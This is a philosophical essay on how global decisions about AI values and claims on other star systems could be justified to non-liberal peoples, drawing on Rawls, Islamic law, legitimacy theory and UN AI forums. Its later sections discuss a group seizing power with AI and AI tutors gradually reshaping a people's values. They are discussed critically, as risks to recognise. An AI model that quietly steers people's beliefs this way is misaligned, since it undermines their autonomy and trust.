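People who could not refuse a decision may still be owed reasons for it. The best-known liberal account of such reasons is public reason, but Rawls designed it for citizens who already regard one another as free and equal. He accepts that anyone who rejects constitutional democracy will reject public reason too. He writes that political liberalism "does not engage" people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth.

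Justifying decisions only to people who accept free and equal citizenship leaves out a small minority in Norway. But a decision about other star systems, or about the values of a very powerful AI, would also apply in Riyadh, Hanoi and Kabul, where many people have never started from that idea. If only liberals can accept the reasons for the decision, they are imposing it on everyone else.

### A separate public reason for peoples

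In §6 of *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls distinguishes the public reason that citizens of a liberal society use to argue about their own constitution from the public reason that peoples use to argue about how to treat one another. The content of the second is the eight principles of the Law of Peoples, such as keeping treaties and not starting wars, and the ideas needed to interpret them.

If Kazanistan wants to close a strait to foreign ships during a holy month, its ministers may tell their own people that the month is sacred, but they must offer Norway a reason that both countries can share, such as a safety clause in a shipping treaty. Rawls places this duty on officials and candidates for office. He says private citizens should ask what foreign policy they would support if they were ministers, and reject politicians who ignore the shared principles.

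Any principle must also pass a test of *reciprocity*. A people that proposes a principle must think it reasonable both to propose it and for other peoples to accept it. A rule that let strong countries annex weak ones would fail. Because the test applies to peoples rather than individuals, Kazanistan can pass it while keeping Christians out of high office, even if those Christians object.

The test leaves the judgment to whoever makes the proposal. Norway has to believe that Kazanistan could reasonably accept a principle, but it can pass the test without asking Kazanistan.

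### Reassuring liberals and answering others

Rawls considers the viewpoint of decent peoples only to assure liberals that their foreign policy is fair to those peoples, and he calls the desire for this assurance "intrinsic to the liberal conception". Liberals can get this assurance without consulting decent peoples, just as a landlord could satisfy himself that new house rules were fair to his tenants without speaking to any of them.

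To Audard, claiming that principles apply universally without consulting the people concerned seems to show no respect for their differences. Rawls could reply that he was writing a guide to liberal foreign policy. A liberal government considering sanctions on Kazanistan should examine its own conduct first, and his method helps it do so. But liberals need to do more than reassure themselves if they want to hold Kazanistan to the result of a deliberation.

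Rawls goes further when he answers the charge of Western bias, saying that nobody can dismiss equality between peoples as a Western idea. Historically, some peoples expected a different relationship. In 1793 the Chinese court treated a British embassy as bearers of tribute, and classical Muslim jurists divided the world into a House of Islam and a House of War. But today almost every government claims equality for itself, and former colonies have demanded it with particular force. Equality between peoples is therefore probably the best premise to use with a non-liberal government, though it is much less useful with a movement that wants a single caliphate.

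### Appealing to norms that governments already share

An organiser can justify a decision to non-liberals by citing rules that their governments have accepted. More than 110 countries, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids any country to claim sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies. An organiser could cite the treaty in Beijing without mentioning individual freedom.

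Such norms leave many questions unsettled. Governments disagree about whether the Outer Space Treaty lets a company own what it mines from an asteroid, as American law has allowed since 2015. No treaty addresses whether a galaxy full of pure bliss would be better than one full of art.

Governments may also accept shared norms for reasons that could change. Audard quotes Tan's view that agreement between liberal and decent peoples is closer to a political compromise than to a consensus on liberal values. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann called it a *modus vivendi*, or truce. Rawls hoped that peoples would come to honour the principles out of conviction. Audard replies that this hope reflects a Protestant culture, in which people are expected to make rules their own, and that in many Muslim societies legal norms have authority only if they are rooted in religious texts. Her claim is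 sweeping about both cultures, but if she is right, a treaty might last longer in Kazanistan if theologians endorsed it than if diplomats praised its fairness.

Anthropologists also warn that shared norms may be shared only by people who talk like diplomats. Boutieri, Everett and Weiss (2025), in *Introduction*, review studies of people who tried to join public debates and failed. They find that public reason requires speakers to set aside their particular identity, consult a private conscience, put religious reasons in secular terms and stay calm. Many people can't or won't do this. Some religious Jews in Israel and the United States deny that anyone can take a moral position from outside a tradition. In the dispute over Danish cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad, Saba Mahmood found that the two sides disagreed about what harm the cartoons had done. In Yemen, by contrast, people argue about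 their most divisive political questions, and sometimes settle them, while chewing qat, a stimulant leaf.

These studies are good evidence that public reason excludes people, but weaker evidence that something else could replace it. Boutieri and colleagues say they cannot offer fully worked-out models, and many of the alternatives they describe depend on people living near one another and having to get along, which is not true of the world's eight billion people as a whole. Still, a decision that rests only on shared international norms might satisfy a foreign ministry but mean nothing to the people the ministry represents.

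### Arguing from within Islamic law

A liberal can also argue from what she believes to be another person's religion or philosophy. She does not claim to share his premises, but tries to show him that he can support liberal terms without giving them up. Rawls calls this *reasoning from conjecture*.

Rawls cites An-Na'im's reading of the Qur'an as a perfect example of the agreement he hopes for. But An-Na'im is a believer arguing for his own view, and he has to reverse the classical rule about which verses take priority. The American political theorist Andrew March took up the harder question of whether Muslims who keep to traditional legal methods could accept citizenship in a liberal state where they are a minority.

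In *Reading Tariq Ramadan* (2007), March explains why liberals should care whether Muslim citizens can find support for liberal principles in Islam, even when those citizens already obey the law. A liberal state does not tell its citizens how its principles fit into a true account of the world. Some citizens may therefore lack any deep reason to put those principles ahead of their religion, and may support them only while their own group is weak. March calls this a "justificatory gap". A believer closes it when she finds support for liberal institutions in her own faith. A Christian might follow John Locke in holding that forced belief can't save anyone, so a state achieves nothing by punishing heresy.

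March argues that liberals may demand that Muslims not use coercion to spread their morality, pursue their grievances through democratic politics, treat non-Muslims justly as a matter of principle, and accept that diversity is permanent, even if Muslims become a majority. Liberals may also demand that Muslims not use violence against their country or expect the state to restrict speech whenever it offends them. But they may not demand that Muslims value personal autonomy or question revelation.

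March (2006), in *Islamic doctrines of citizenship in liberal democracies*, looks for Islamic grounds for living in a non-Muslim state, being loyal to it and cooperating with its other citizens. He finds strong arguments for all three, many of them in medieval legal works. The table gives some of the main arguments, which he develops in *Islam and Liberal Citizenship* (2009).

| Question | Traditional objection | Traditional ground for accepting |
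|---|---|---|
| May a Muslim live in a non-Muslim state? | Living there strengthens unbelievers | She may stay if she can practise her religion openly |
| Does she owe it loyalty? | She may not help non-Muslims to fight Muslims | By accepting its protection she makes a covenant, and God commands believers to keep covenants |
| May she form bonds with non-Muslims? | Believers should not take unbelievers as allies | The Qur'an permits kindness and justice towards those who do not fight Muslims |
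| May she take part in its politics? | Taking part supports a non-Islamic system | Taking part protects the welfare of Muslims |

March could find no traditional ground for a Muslim to fight for a non-Muslim state against Muslims, even Muslims who had invaded it. He concluded that a liberal state should be satisfied if a Muslim citizen stays neutral in such a war and promises not to harm the state.

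March (2007) argues in *Islamic Foundations for a Social Contract in non-Muslim Liberal Democracies* that political liberalism can accommodate pious Muslims because it makes no controversial claims about ultimate truth. In *Are Secularism and Neutrality Attractive to Religious Minorities?*, he explains that they may worry that pledging loyalty to a non-Islamic state looks like professing a non-Islamic truth. A state that stays neutral about truth eases this worry. Some Muslim scholars, however, see a state's secularism as one more reason to keep their distance from it.

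The usual objection is that people may accept liberal terms only out of prudence. A speaker in a talk published by the University of Oxford (2025) says that many Muslim scholars treat cooperation with liberalism as a tolerable compromise, while their ideal remains some form of Islamic government. March shows that better reasons for acceptance are available, but not how many Muslims hold them. Judging people by their religion's legal texts is also risky. In 1916 Sidney Catts won the governorship of Florida after warning voters that Catholics were more loyal to the pope than to the country, although many Catholics were loyal Americans.

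Two of March's best arguments would probably not carry over to a global deliberation, which he was not writing about. The argument from covenant concerns a person who accepts a state's protection, usually by moving there or choosing to stay. People can't choose to join or leave humanity in this way. A treaty could serve as the covenant, since treaties also carry weight in Islamic law, but it would commit only the countries that signed it.

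The other difficulty is that a long reflection could not be neutral about ultimate truth, because its purpose is to find out what is valuable. Jurists who could live under a state with no official view of the good would face an assembly that announced one. To keep their support, the assembly would have to separate its rules from its conclusions about value and ask them to accept only the rules.

### Counting only the objections of the reasonable

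A liberal might answer that no justification can satisfy everyone, and that a decision is legitimate if all reasonable people could accept it. Quong takes this view of the basic principles of a liberal state. Its strength is that a person who wants to dominate others cannot block a fair rule by refusing to agree.

Rawls says in §17 that no argument convinces everybody, and that some peoples have aims that rule out compromise. His example is the American Civil War. In 1864 Jefferson Davis, the southern president, reportedly said the war would continue until the North recognised the South's right to govern itself. Lincoln told Congress that only war could decide the issue. Rawls also concedes that fundamentalists will see the world he hopes for as a "nightmare of social fragmentation and false doctrines", and he does not think philosophy can reconcile them to it.

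This approach lets whoever defines "reasonable" choose whose agreement is needed. An ayatollah could likewise say that a law is legitimate if everyone who sincerely submits to God could accept it. Liberals can reply that their standard protects the people it leaves out. A fundamentalist in Oslo can worship, publish and vote, while an atheist in Tehran cannot safely do the same. This is a good reason to prefer the liberal standard, but it isn't one the fundamentalist accepts.

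How much people must accept to count as reasonable also matters. Boutieri and colleagues argue that many ways of life are neither liberal nor illiberal. They mention the Belyuen, a small indigenous community in northern Australia, whose social life centres on relationships more than on individuals. The Belyuen may not share the liberal picture of citizens as free and equal, but that does not mean they want to rule others.

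Rawls sets a lower standard for peoples than for citizens, requiring only that a people be ready to treat other peoples as equals. If organisers of a global deliberation disregarded some objections as unreasonable, they could defend this standard more easily than the one for citizens. Under it, they could set aside a country's demand for privileges that it denied to others, much as Forst would, but they would have to answer a people whose objection came from a different idea of the person.

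### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

So far, the result to be justified has come from people, but AI might produce one much faster. In their 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for governing even a distant future with advanced AI and space settlements. They call the long reflection "faint-hearted" liberalism, because it sounds liberal in general terms but could become illiberal in practice.

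In one version of the proposed deliberation, humanity delays major change while it thinks. But an economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years, so a 200-year reflection could prepare for such change only by blocking growth. In another version, liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries through elections, markets and public argument, so the proposal adds nothing obviously new.

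In the last version, people hand the reflection over to a superintelligent AI, which might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If its verdict is very different from what people believe, requiring society to obey it would be illiberal. The arrangement would be liberal if the AI could only propose its ideas and defend them in public like anyone else, but then it might fail to persuade people and so change little.

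The dilemma also applies to human reflection. The reasoning of a philosopher who spent ten thousand years on ethics would be no easier to follow than a machine's, and people who had not shared those years would have no more reason to obey her.

Proposals sometimes change more than Goldstein and Salib suggest. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding in 1948, but many countries later copied parts of it into their constitutions. As a middle course, peoples could examine a verdict and adopt it by treaty or through their own institutions. The verdict would then bind them because they had enacted it, and a non-liberal people could adopt it for its own reasons. But that takes time, and a people might still refuse.

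Goldstein and Salib's case against imposing a verdict offers non-liberals less protection than it first appears to. They compare two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power and has a 20% chance of achieving half of all possible value, for an average of 10%. In the other, liberal institutions achieve 45% for certain, so the liberal strategy wins. But if the group had a 95% chance of success, its average would be 47.5%, and the same calculation would favour seizing power. They argue that liberal institutions will produce the most value, not that people have a right to refuse. They also measure value mostly by how well people's preferences are satisfied, which someone who believes God judges those preferences has little reason to accept.

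### First claims on other star systems

Suppose an AI-run reflection concludes that humanity should divide all reachable star systems equally among everyone alive. If the AI only proposes this, a country with fast rockets can ignore it and take whatever it reaches first, and the others have to live with that country's choice. When a decision can't be left to each people, somebody's rule will apply even if no verdict is imposed, so declining to impose one does not leave everyone free.

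Goldstein and Salib worry less than MacAskill about first claims. They think clear property rights in medium-sized portions tend to work best, even if they go to whoever arrives first, because trade will move resources to the people who can use them best. They point out that Standard Oil's early lead did not last, but the American government broke up that company, and no government could easily do the same to one several light-years away. Property rights also bind people who never agreed to them. A latecomer who lands on a claimed planet may face force, and the chance to buy a star is useless to a people that thinks nobody can own one.

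Arguments from within a tradition would not settle the matter either. A Muslim jurist could cite a saying of Muhammad that whoever revives dead land owns it, which seems to favour settlers. Another could cite the saying that people share water, pasture and fire. A third might add that classical jurists generally did not let someone keep barren land merely by marking it out, so planting a flag with a probe would not be enough to establish ownership. The jurists would have good reason to distrust outsiders who quoted only the saying that suited them.

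A temporary ban on claims is easier to justify than any final division. It extends a principle that most governments have already accepted in the Outer Space Treaty. It passes Rawls's test of reciprocity because it restrains the countries that propose it as much as the others. It also doesn't require anyone to accept a theory of what the stars are for. Forst's criteria would let the ban bind a country that refused only because it expected to win the race. Other peoples would have a much weaker case for enforcing the AI's equal division against a people that objected to owning stars at all. The ban would need an expiry date, because a permanent ban would itself be a final decision.

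### AI systems as judges

Suppose the AI concludes that AI systems should replace human judges in criminal trials because they make fewer mistakes. Norway might agree, but Kazanistan's scholars might refuse, citing a well-known saying of Muhammad that two of every three judges will go to hell. They could argue that a judge must fear God's judgment, and that a machine has no reason to.

Each country can decide for itself whether to use AI in its courts, since a court in Oslo can do so without changing trials in Kazanistan. It is enough for the deliberation to propose a verdict, which Kazanistan can ignore now and accept later. Kazanistan's scholars could watch how often Norway's courts convicted innocent people, and might accept AI as an adviser to a human judge, who would still answer to God for the sentence.

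The people harmed by waiting are defendants whom a human judge wrongly convicts. Rawls's list of human rights proper includes fair trials, so other peoples could object if Kazanistan's judges took bribes or refused to hear the defence. But they could not treat the use of human judges itself as a violation, because every country has relied on human judges until now.

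## What would make a global deliberation legitimate

A ban on claiming other star systems would need an institution to interpret it and act against countries that broke it. A country that lost a ruling would ask why it should comply. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) addresses this question for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. Allen Buchanan is the philosopher who found Rawls's list of human rights too short, and Robert Keohane is an American political scientist.

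On one account, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule. This means that its officials are justified in making rules and penalising those who break them, and that people subject to the rules have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like a particular rule. For example, someone who joins a chess club and agrees to its rules has a moral reason to follow the dress code even if she thinks it is silly.

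An institution can be legitimate without being just. People disagree about what justice requires, and if everyone supported only institutions that met their own ideal, no institution would get enough support to work. Legitimacy is a lower standard that suits a world of liberal and non-liberal societies, since Norway and Kazanistan might both support an institution that neither considers fully just.

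### Why consent and voting are not enough

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest view of legitimacy, that an institution is legitimate if governments agreed to create it. They object that many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' human rights, so they have no legitimacy to give an institution. A defender might say that requiring every state's consent protects weak countries from strong ones. They answer that it would also give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside institutions than inside them.

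Counting only the consent of democracies is better, but it isn't enough either. A small democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO, because staying out would damage its economy. Once it has joined, officials make many decisions that its voters have almost no influence over. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens, not to the foreigners their decisions affect.

Buchanan and Keohane also do not require a global democracy in which everyone has an equal say. There is no world parliament, and one made up of existing states would include many that are undemocratic. There is also no worldwide public that regularly discusses common problems. A democracy worth having needs a free press and checks on officials as well as elections.

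### The criteria

Their own standard combines several criteria:

- *Democratic consent.* Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to support the institution.
- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery.
- *Comparative benefit.* It provides something valuable, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
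- *Integrity.* It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims to have. The UN fell short in its Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food in the 1990s. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.
- *Accountability and openness to revision.* Outsiders can find out what the institution does, demand reasons for it and challenge its goals.

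The last criterion requires more than ordinary accountability. The World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want people to be able to contest who holds an institution to account and by what standards. They rely on independent organisations to gather and interpret the information people need to do this. If an institution refuses to provide that information, outsiders may presume the worst, as a buyer may when a seller won't let a mechanic inspect a used car.

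### The special position of democracies

Only democracies' refusal counts heavily against an institution, and they need not all agree. Some may prefer to stay out, as Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002, and a democracy fighting an unjust war can't discredit an institution by objecting to being stopped. But by V-Dem's figures, only 26% of humanity lives in democracies. The consent of Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined non-liberal people, would carry no special weight, although Rawls would treat it as equal to Norway's.

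The distinction depends on how a country is governed, not on its culture, so a devoutly religious democracy would count as much as a secular one if it respected its citizens' rights. Buchanan and Keohane's human rights requirement also protects people in autocracies, and independent organisations are supposed to bring those people's interests to an institution's attention. But such organisations work most freely in democracies. A Chinese citizen who tried to start one could end up in prison, like Xu Zhiyong, so the people whose governments' consent counts for least may also have the fewest organisations to speak for them.

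The United States, the most powerful democracy, currently withholds its consent. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the country rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). This refusal alone would not make a global institution illegitimate on this standard. But the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN panel's report (summarised in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). An institution that could not influence how that computing power was used might do too little good to meet the test of comparative benefit.

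### Applying the standard to a long reflection

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that make rules. Their standard would therefore cover the ban on irreversible choices from the first day, but not an assembly that only discussed values, unless its conclusions became binding. They discussed neither case, so applying their standard here is an inference.

*Democratic consent* would be fairly easy to build in. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that countries could periodically reaffirm the treaties that create an institution. If they had to renew the ban every twenty years, later generations would not have to obey it merely because their ancestors had signed.

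*Minimal moral acceptability* limits what the institution may do. For example, it could not starve a country into obeying the ban. This requirement would not automatically exclude a persecuting state such as Orlenia, but such members can damage the institution. Buchanan and Keohane note that the presence of notorious abusers discredited the UN's Human Rights Commission, which Libya chaired in 2003.

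*Comparative benefit* fits much less well, because no humanity-wide deliberation exists to compare a new one with. Organisers could, though, compare the ban with an uncontrolled race to claim other star systems. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, also allows that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds, even without democracy or a fair agreement. Economists can study whether the WTO has increased trade, but nobody could measure the benefit of the deliberation itself in a way that everyone accepted, because people who disagree about what is valuable will also disagree about whether a deliberation about value has gone well.

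Buchanan and Keohane's standard makes an exception for serious failings if there is no feasible alternative, the situation would be grim enough without the institution, and the institution is able and willing to correct itself. Organisers who believed that the whole future was at stake could use this exception to excuse almost anything, so the requirement of self-correction would have to be strict.

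*Integrity* would mean keeping promises about the process. An assembly that claimed to be open to every view would lack integrity if its staff prepared careful briefings on utilitarianism but only one page on Islam.

*Openness to revision* creates the biggest problem, since nobody can recall probes that left for other galaxies a century ago, or punish the officials who launched them. This is another reason to prefer a renewable ban to any final choice. A choice would have a stronger claim to legitimacy if it left room for correction, for instance by allowing settlement of only a few star systems. Waiting also causes permanent losses, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

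### Legislating for humanity

Some critics doubt that anyone is entitled to start a global deliberation. MacAskill says that "we" should push the future towards open-minded and morally exploratory values. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislator without authority or consent from the living, let alone from future people. He also thinks that keeping many values under consideration is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating people who are closed-minded or wary of moral experiments. Borrowing from Kukathas, he adds that it is very bad for people to be implicated in ends they find repugnant, so they may well be indignant when others promote such ends in humanity's name.

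Schliesser's charge goes too far as a complaint about a book. He grants that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal, and people may argue for a better future without asking permission. Benjamin Lay, the Quaker abolitionist whom MacAskill admires, opposed slavery without a mandate from slaveholders. The charge is much stronger against advocates who work with a government or an AI company that could impose a ban or host a constitutional convention.

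Buchanan and Keohane offer such advocates a partial defence, because they judge an institution mainly by how it works, not by who founded it. On this view, a self-appointed group could create a legitimate institution. But founders choose the first questions, the staff and the rules of debate, and these choices may shape the result before anyone else can challenge them. Founders could let the participants replace them, change the questions or end the project, to show that they did not mean to legislate.

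### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The closest thing to a worldwide forum on AI met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the European Journal of International Law's blog, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations.

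Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Dialogue covers only non-military AI, meets for up to two days a year and produces a summary drafted by its two chairs. Five-minute speeches from 163 delegations would take almost fourteen hours. The Dialogue lets countries state their views but makes no rules, so Buchanan and Keohane's standard does not strictly apply to it. A second meeting will be held in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly may then decide whether to continue it.

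EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the Geneva statements from the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of more than 130 developing countries), Türkiye, Japan or a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 (2026) called the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI, and wanted states to remain at the centre with full respect for their sovereignty.

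These omissions are only limited evidence of how the blocs view the subjects they left out. Japan is a liberal democracy, and Uruguay's delegation delivered the Group of 77's statement. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency, lists human rights among the subjects that participants stressed. The chairs also counted respect for human rights among four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The statements are better evidence of what the blocs wanted most, which for the Group of 77 was money, computing power and skills.

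Governments' priorities also differed from those of most other participants. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received beforehand, only governments put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. These groups had chosen to take part, so their submissions don't show what the public thinks, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a government's priorities are its people's.

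Access was uneven too. Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that the organisers admitted only people they had reviewed in advance. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that campaign groups later asked for visa help for people from poorer countries, speaking places for Indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities, and a way for those who could not take the floor to contribute.

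The Dialogue also has competitors. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and that the United States and 34 others signed their own statement on AI in June. A humanity-wide deliberation could split in the same way, with each side claiming to speak for everyone.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

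Other forums bring together ordinary people instead of delegations. The Global Citizens' Assembly chose the 105 members of its 2026 assembly on food and climate using a lottery that picked random points on a world map, weighted by population. It capped the number of members from any one country or region, aimed to include at least 60 countries and slightly favoured places most at risk from climate change, according to the organisation's *The Civic Assembly*. Local organisations then looked for willing people near each point. The members met online for fourteen three-hour sessions between January and March, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

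A lottery based purely on population would give about 78 of the 105 places to people living under autocracies, by V-Dem's figures, and about 37 to China and India. The caps would reduce the number from those two countries. The need for a local partner could matter more, because an authoritarian government may decide which organisations can operate and therefore who can recruit participants.

The assembly's influence on decisions is indirect. It supports Brazil's effort to give citizens a formal part in the UN climate talks, but national governments make the decisions there.

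In 2023, a Stanford laboratory led by James Fishkin, who had helped design the Zeguo poll, ran a deliberative poll about AI chatbots for the technology company Meta. The participants lived in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, all democracies. Meta remained free to ignore the results, whereas Zeguo's leaders had committed in advance to following theirs.

Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a proposal for AI that combines a worldwide assembly chosen by lot with community assemblies that people organise themselves. This would let people contribute without being chosen by lot, but it would favour communities that already had the time, money and freedom to organise.

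### How to divide the seats

Buchanan and Keohane's standard does not say who should have how many votes. Each of the obvious rules favours somebody.

| Rule | Whom it favours | Who does badly |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Governments, especially those of small countries | People in large countries; dissenters |
| Governments vote in proportion to population | China and India, with about 35% of the votes between them | Small countries; dissenters |
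| Individuals chosen by lot | People whom no government or religious leader speaks for | Small peoples; governments |
| Seats for traditions | Religions with recognised leaders | People who disagree with those leaders or belong to no tradition |

The UN General Assembly already uses the first rule, giving each state one vote. It appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to a UN press report. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India. That is hard to justify if individuals are what matters, though it prevents larger countries from deciding everything for small ones.

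Weighting votes by population isn't fairer to individuals if governments cast the votes. Chinese dissenters, for example, would add to the voting power of the government they opposed. Autocratic governments would also control most of the votes, even if India counted as a democracy.

A lottery avoids this by letting people speak for themselves, but it would probably miss small peoples such as the Sami. An assembly would need about 57,000 seats to have an even chance of including anyone from a people of 100,000, so reserving a few seats for small peoples would be much more practical.

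Giving traditions their own seats would help believers who live as minorities in many countries. The Catholic Church already has something similar, since the Holy See is a UN observer state. Hindus and Sunni Muslims have no equivalent. Extending the arrangement would be fairer to other religions, but a Brazilian Catholic would then be represented by both her government and her church, while a Brazilian atheist might be represented only by the government.

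Organisers could combine rules so that no single group controlled the outcome. The European Union does this for many of its laws, which need the support of 55% of member countries representing 65% of its population. With the same thresholds worldwide, neither many small states nor a few very populous ones could pass a proposal alone, but China and India together could almost block any proposal. Such a block would be useful against an irreversible choice but harmful if it stopped the ban from being adopted, because everyone would then be free to race. A demanding rule therefore suits a vote to lift the ban better than a vote to adopt it.

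## Whether AI-assisted reflection would assimilate non-liberal traditions

However organisers divide the seats, the delegates would probably consult AI systems. Suppose Kazanistan's delegates discuss religion and politics with an AI adviser for thirty years, then decide that non-Muslims may hold high office. Rawls hoped that decent peoples would reform themselves in roughly this way, and a liberal might say that the delegates had learned something. A theologian in Kazanistan might say that a foreign machine had assimilated them, gradually replacing their way of thinking with that of its makers. The delegates' approval of the result wouldn't show who was right, because assimilated people usually approve of what they have become.

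### Mozert v. Hawkins

American judges faced a similar dispute in the 1980s. Public schools in Hawkins County, Tennessee, required children to read a series of textbooks with stories from many cultures. Vicki Frost, a fundamentalist Christian, found a story in her daughter's book that seemed to endorse telepathy. Stolzenberg (1993), in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, describes other material she found, including the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, women in untraditional roles, and a passage in which Anne Frank urges a friend to find some religion without insisting on her own.

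Some schools let the children of objecting parents use other books, until the school board voted unanimously to stop this. Seven families sued in December 1983. They asked the schools only to excuse their own children from reading class and keep them in school for the rest of the day, without changing the lessons for everyone else. After a trial, a judge ordered the schools to do so. He also awarded the families more than $50,000, according to Christianity Today's *Striking down the Textbook Rulings*.

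An appeals court overturned that decision in August 1987 because the schools had exposed the children to other beliefs without making them affirm or deny any. Chief Judge Pierce Lively said it would have been "a different case" if the schools had required pupils to say that all religions are merely different roads to God, Education Week (1987) reported.

Stolzenberg thinks the judges missed that the parents were objecting to even-handedness itself. A child who reads about many religions, each presented with the same respect, may keep her parents' faith but come to see it as one opinion among several. These parents already considered that a loss. A long reflection would ask adults to consider different values in much the same way. A devout woman who agrees to weigh revelation against utilitarianism has started to treat revelation as one view among several, whatever she concludes.

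The case is weaker evidence about adults than about children, though. The parents had read the books themselves and thought their own faith was safe, so their complaint applies more to AI tutors than to AI advisers for adult delegates. Stolzenberg acknowledges that shielding children leaves them less prepared to take part in a democracy with people unlike themselves.

American law has since moved towards the parents. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a Maryland school district must let parents withdraw young children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The majority considered the children's age and whether the lessons pressured them to conform, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025). Teachers had been advised to answer one kind of remark about a transgender character with "That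 comment is hurtful." The dissenting justices repeated the view that exposure to ideas does not by itself force anyone to give up a belief.

These factors are useful for judging AI systems too. An adviser that lays out arguments when a bishop asks for them is very different from one that tells a seven-year-old her father's view is hurtful. But a tradition that opted out would still be affected by the deliberation's result.

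Liberals can also admit that exposure isn't neutral and defend it anyway, as Macedo does for civic education. In *Diversity and Distrust*, a review of Macedo's book, Galston reports Macedo's view that America has celebrated diversity without doing enough to promote the shared beliefs and virtues that liberal democracy needs. This is a reasonable defence of what a state teaches its future citizens, but it is harder to extend to Kazanistan, whose people are not about to become citizens of a liberal state.

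### Telling learning from assimilation

Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025), a Scottish-born philosopher, thought that people always reason from within some tradition, by standards that tradition has developed. He saw liberalism as one such tradition, not a neutral position from which to judge the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes his own path from Marxism through atheism to the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas.

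In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre explained how a tradition can change for good reasons. It enters an "epistemological crisis" when it keeps failing to solve problems that it recognises as serious by its own standards. To get out of the crisis, its members need new ideas that do three things:

1. They solve the problems.
2. They explain why the tradition could not solve them before.
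3. They keep a basic continuity with what its members have always believed.

If members can't find such ideas, a rival tradition may be able to explain their failure better than they can. MacIntyre thought they would then have good reason, by their own standards, to accept the rival as superior. So even a conversion to liberalism could count as learning.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that AI systems should distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. It is a sign of improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it makes sense of a conflict between values. For example, respect for one's listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

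Two further checks matter when the reasons for a new view come from an AI. People should still hold the view after they learn how the AI influenced them, and a differently built AI should have led them to much the same view.

### Women judges in Kazanistan

Suppose Kazanistan has only male judges today, and thirty years from now it appoints women, when most of its people say that Islam permits women to be judges. This change could happen in at least two ways.

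In one, legal scholars notice that wives won't describe abuse in front of male judges, so courts keep reaching wrong verdicts. The scholars ask an AI to search centuries of legal writing. It finds that Hanafi jurists allowed women to judge all but the most serious criminal cases, and that al-Tabari, who died in 923, reportedly allowed them to judge all cases. The scholars conclude that the ban rested on assumptions about women's experience of public life that no longer hold.

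In the other, a foreign company supplies every child with an AI tutor. The tutor never criticises the courts, but half the judges in its stories are women. When children ask about religion, it sets out several views and asks which they find convincing. Thirty years later the old scholars have died and hardly anyone remembers the reasons for the ban.

| Test | Scholars with a search tool | Children with a foreign tutor |
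|---|---|---|
| The tradition recognised a problem | Yes, wrong verdicts | No |
| The new rule explains what was wrong with the old one | Yes | No |
| It continues from earlier commitments | Yes, with texts to support it | People say so but can't show how |
| People would keep the view if they knew how they got it | Probably | Hard to tell |
| Another AI would have led them there | Probably, since anyone can check the texts | Perhaps not |

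The scholars learned something according to these tests, and the children didn't. But an AI that searches thousands of books also ranks what it finds. If it put al-Tabari at the top and the majority who disagreed with him far below, the scholars would be learning from somebody else's selection. They would also need to see the best case against the reform.

The fourth test is the weakest, because the tutor shaped the standards its pupils would use to judge its influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe an extreme version of this problem in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, where they point out that developers could train digital beings to endorse their situation, however bad it was.

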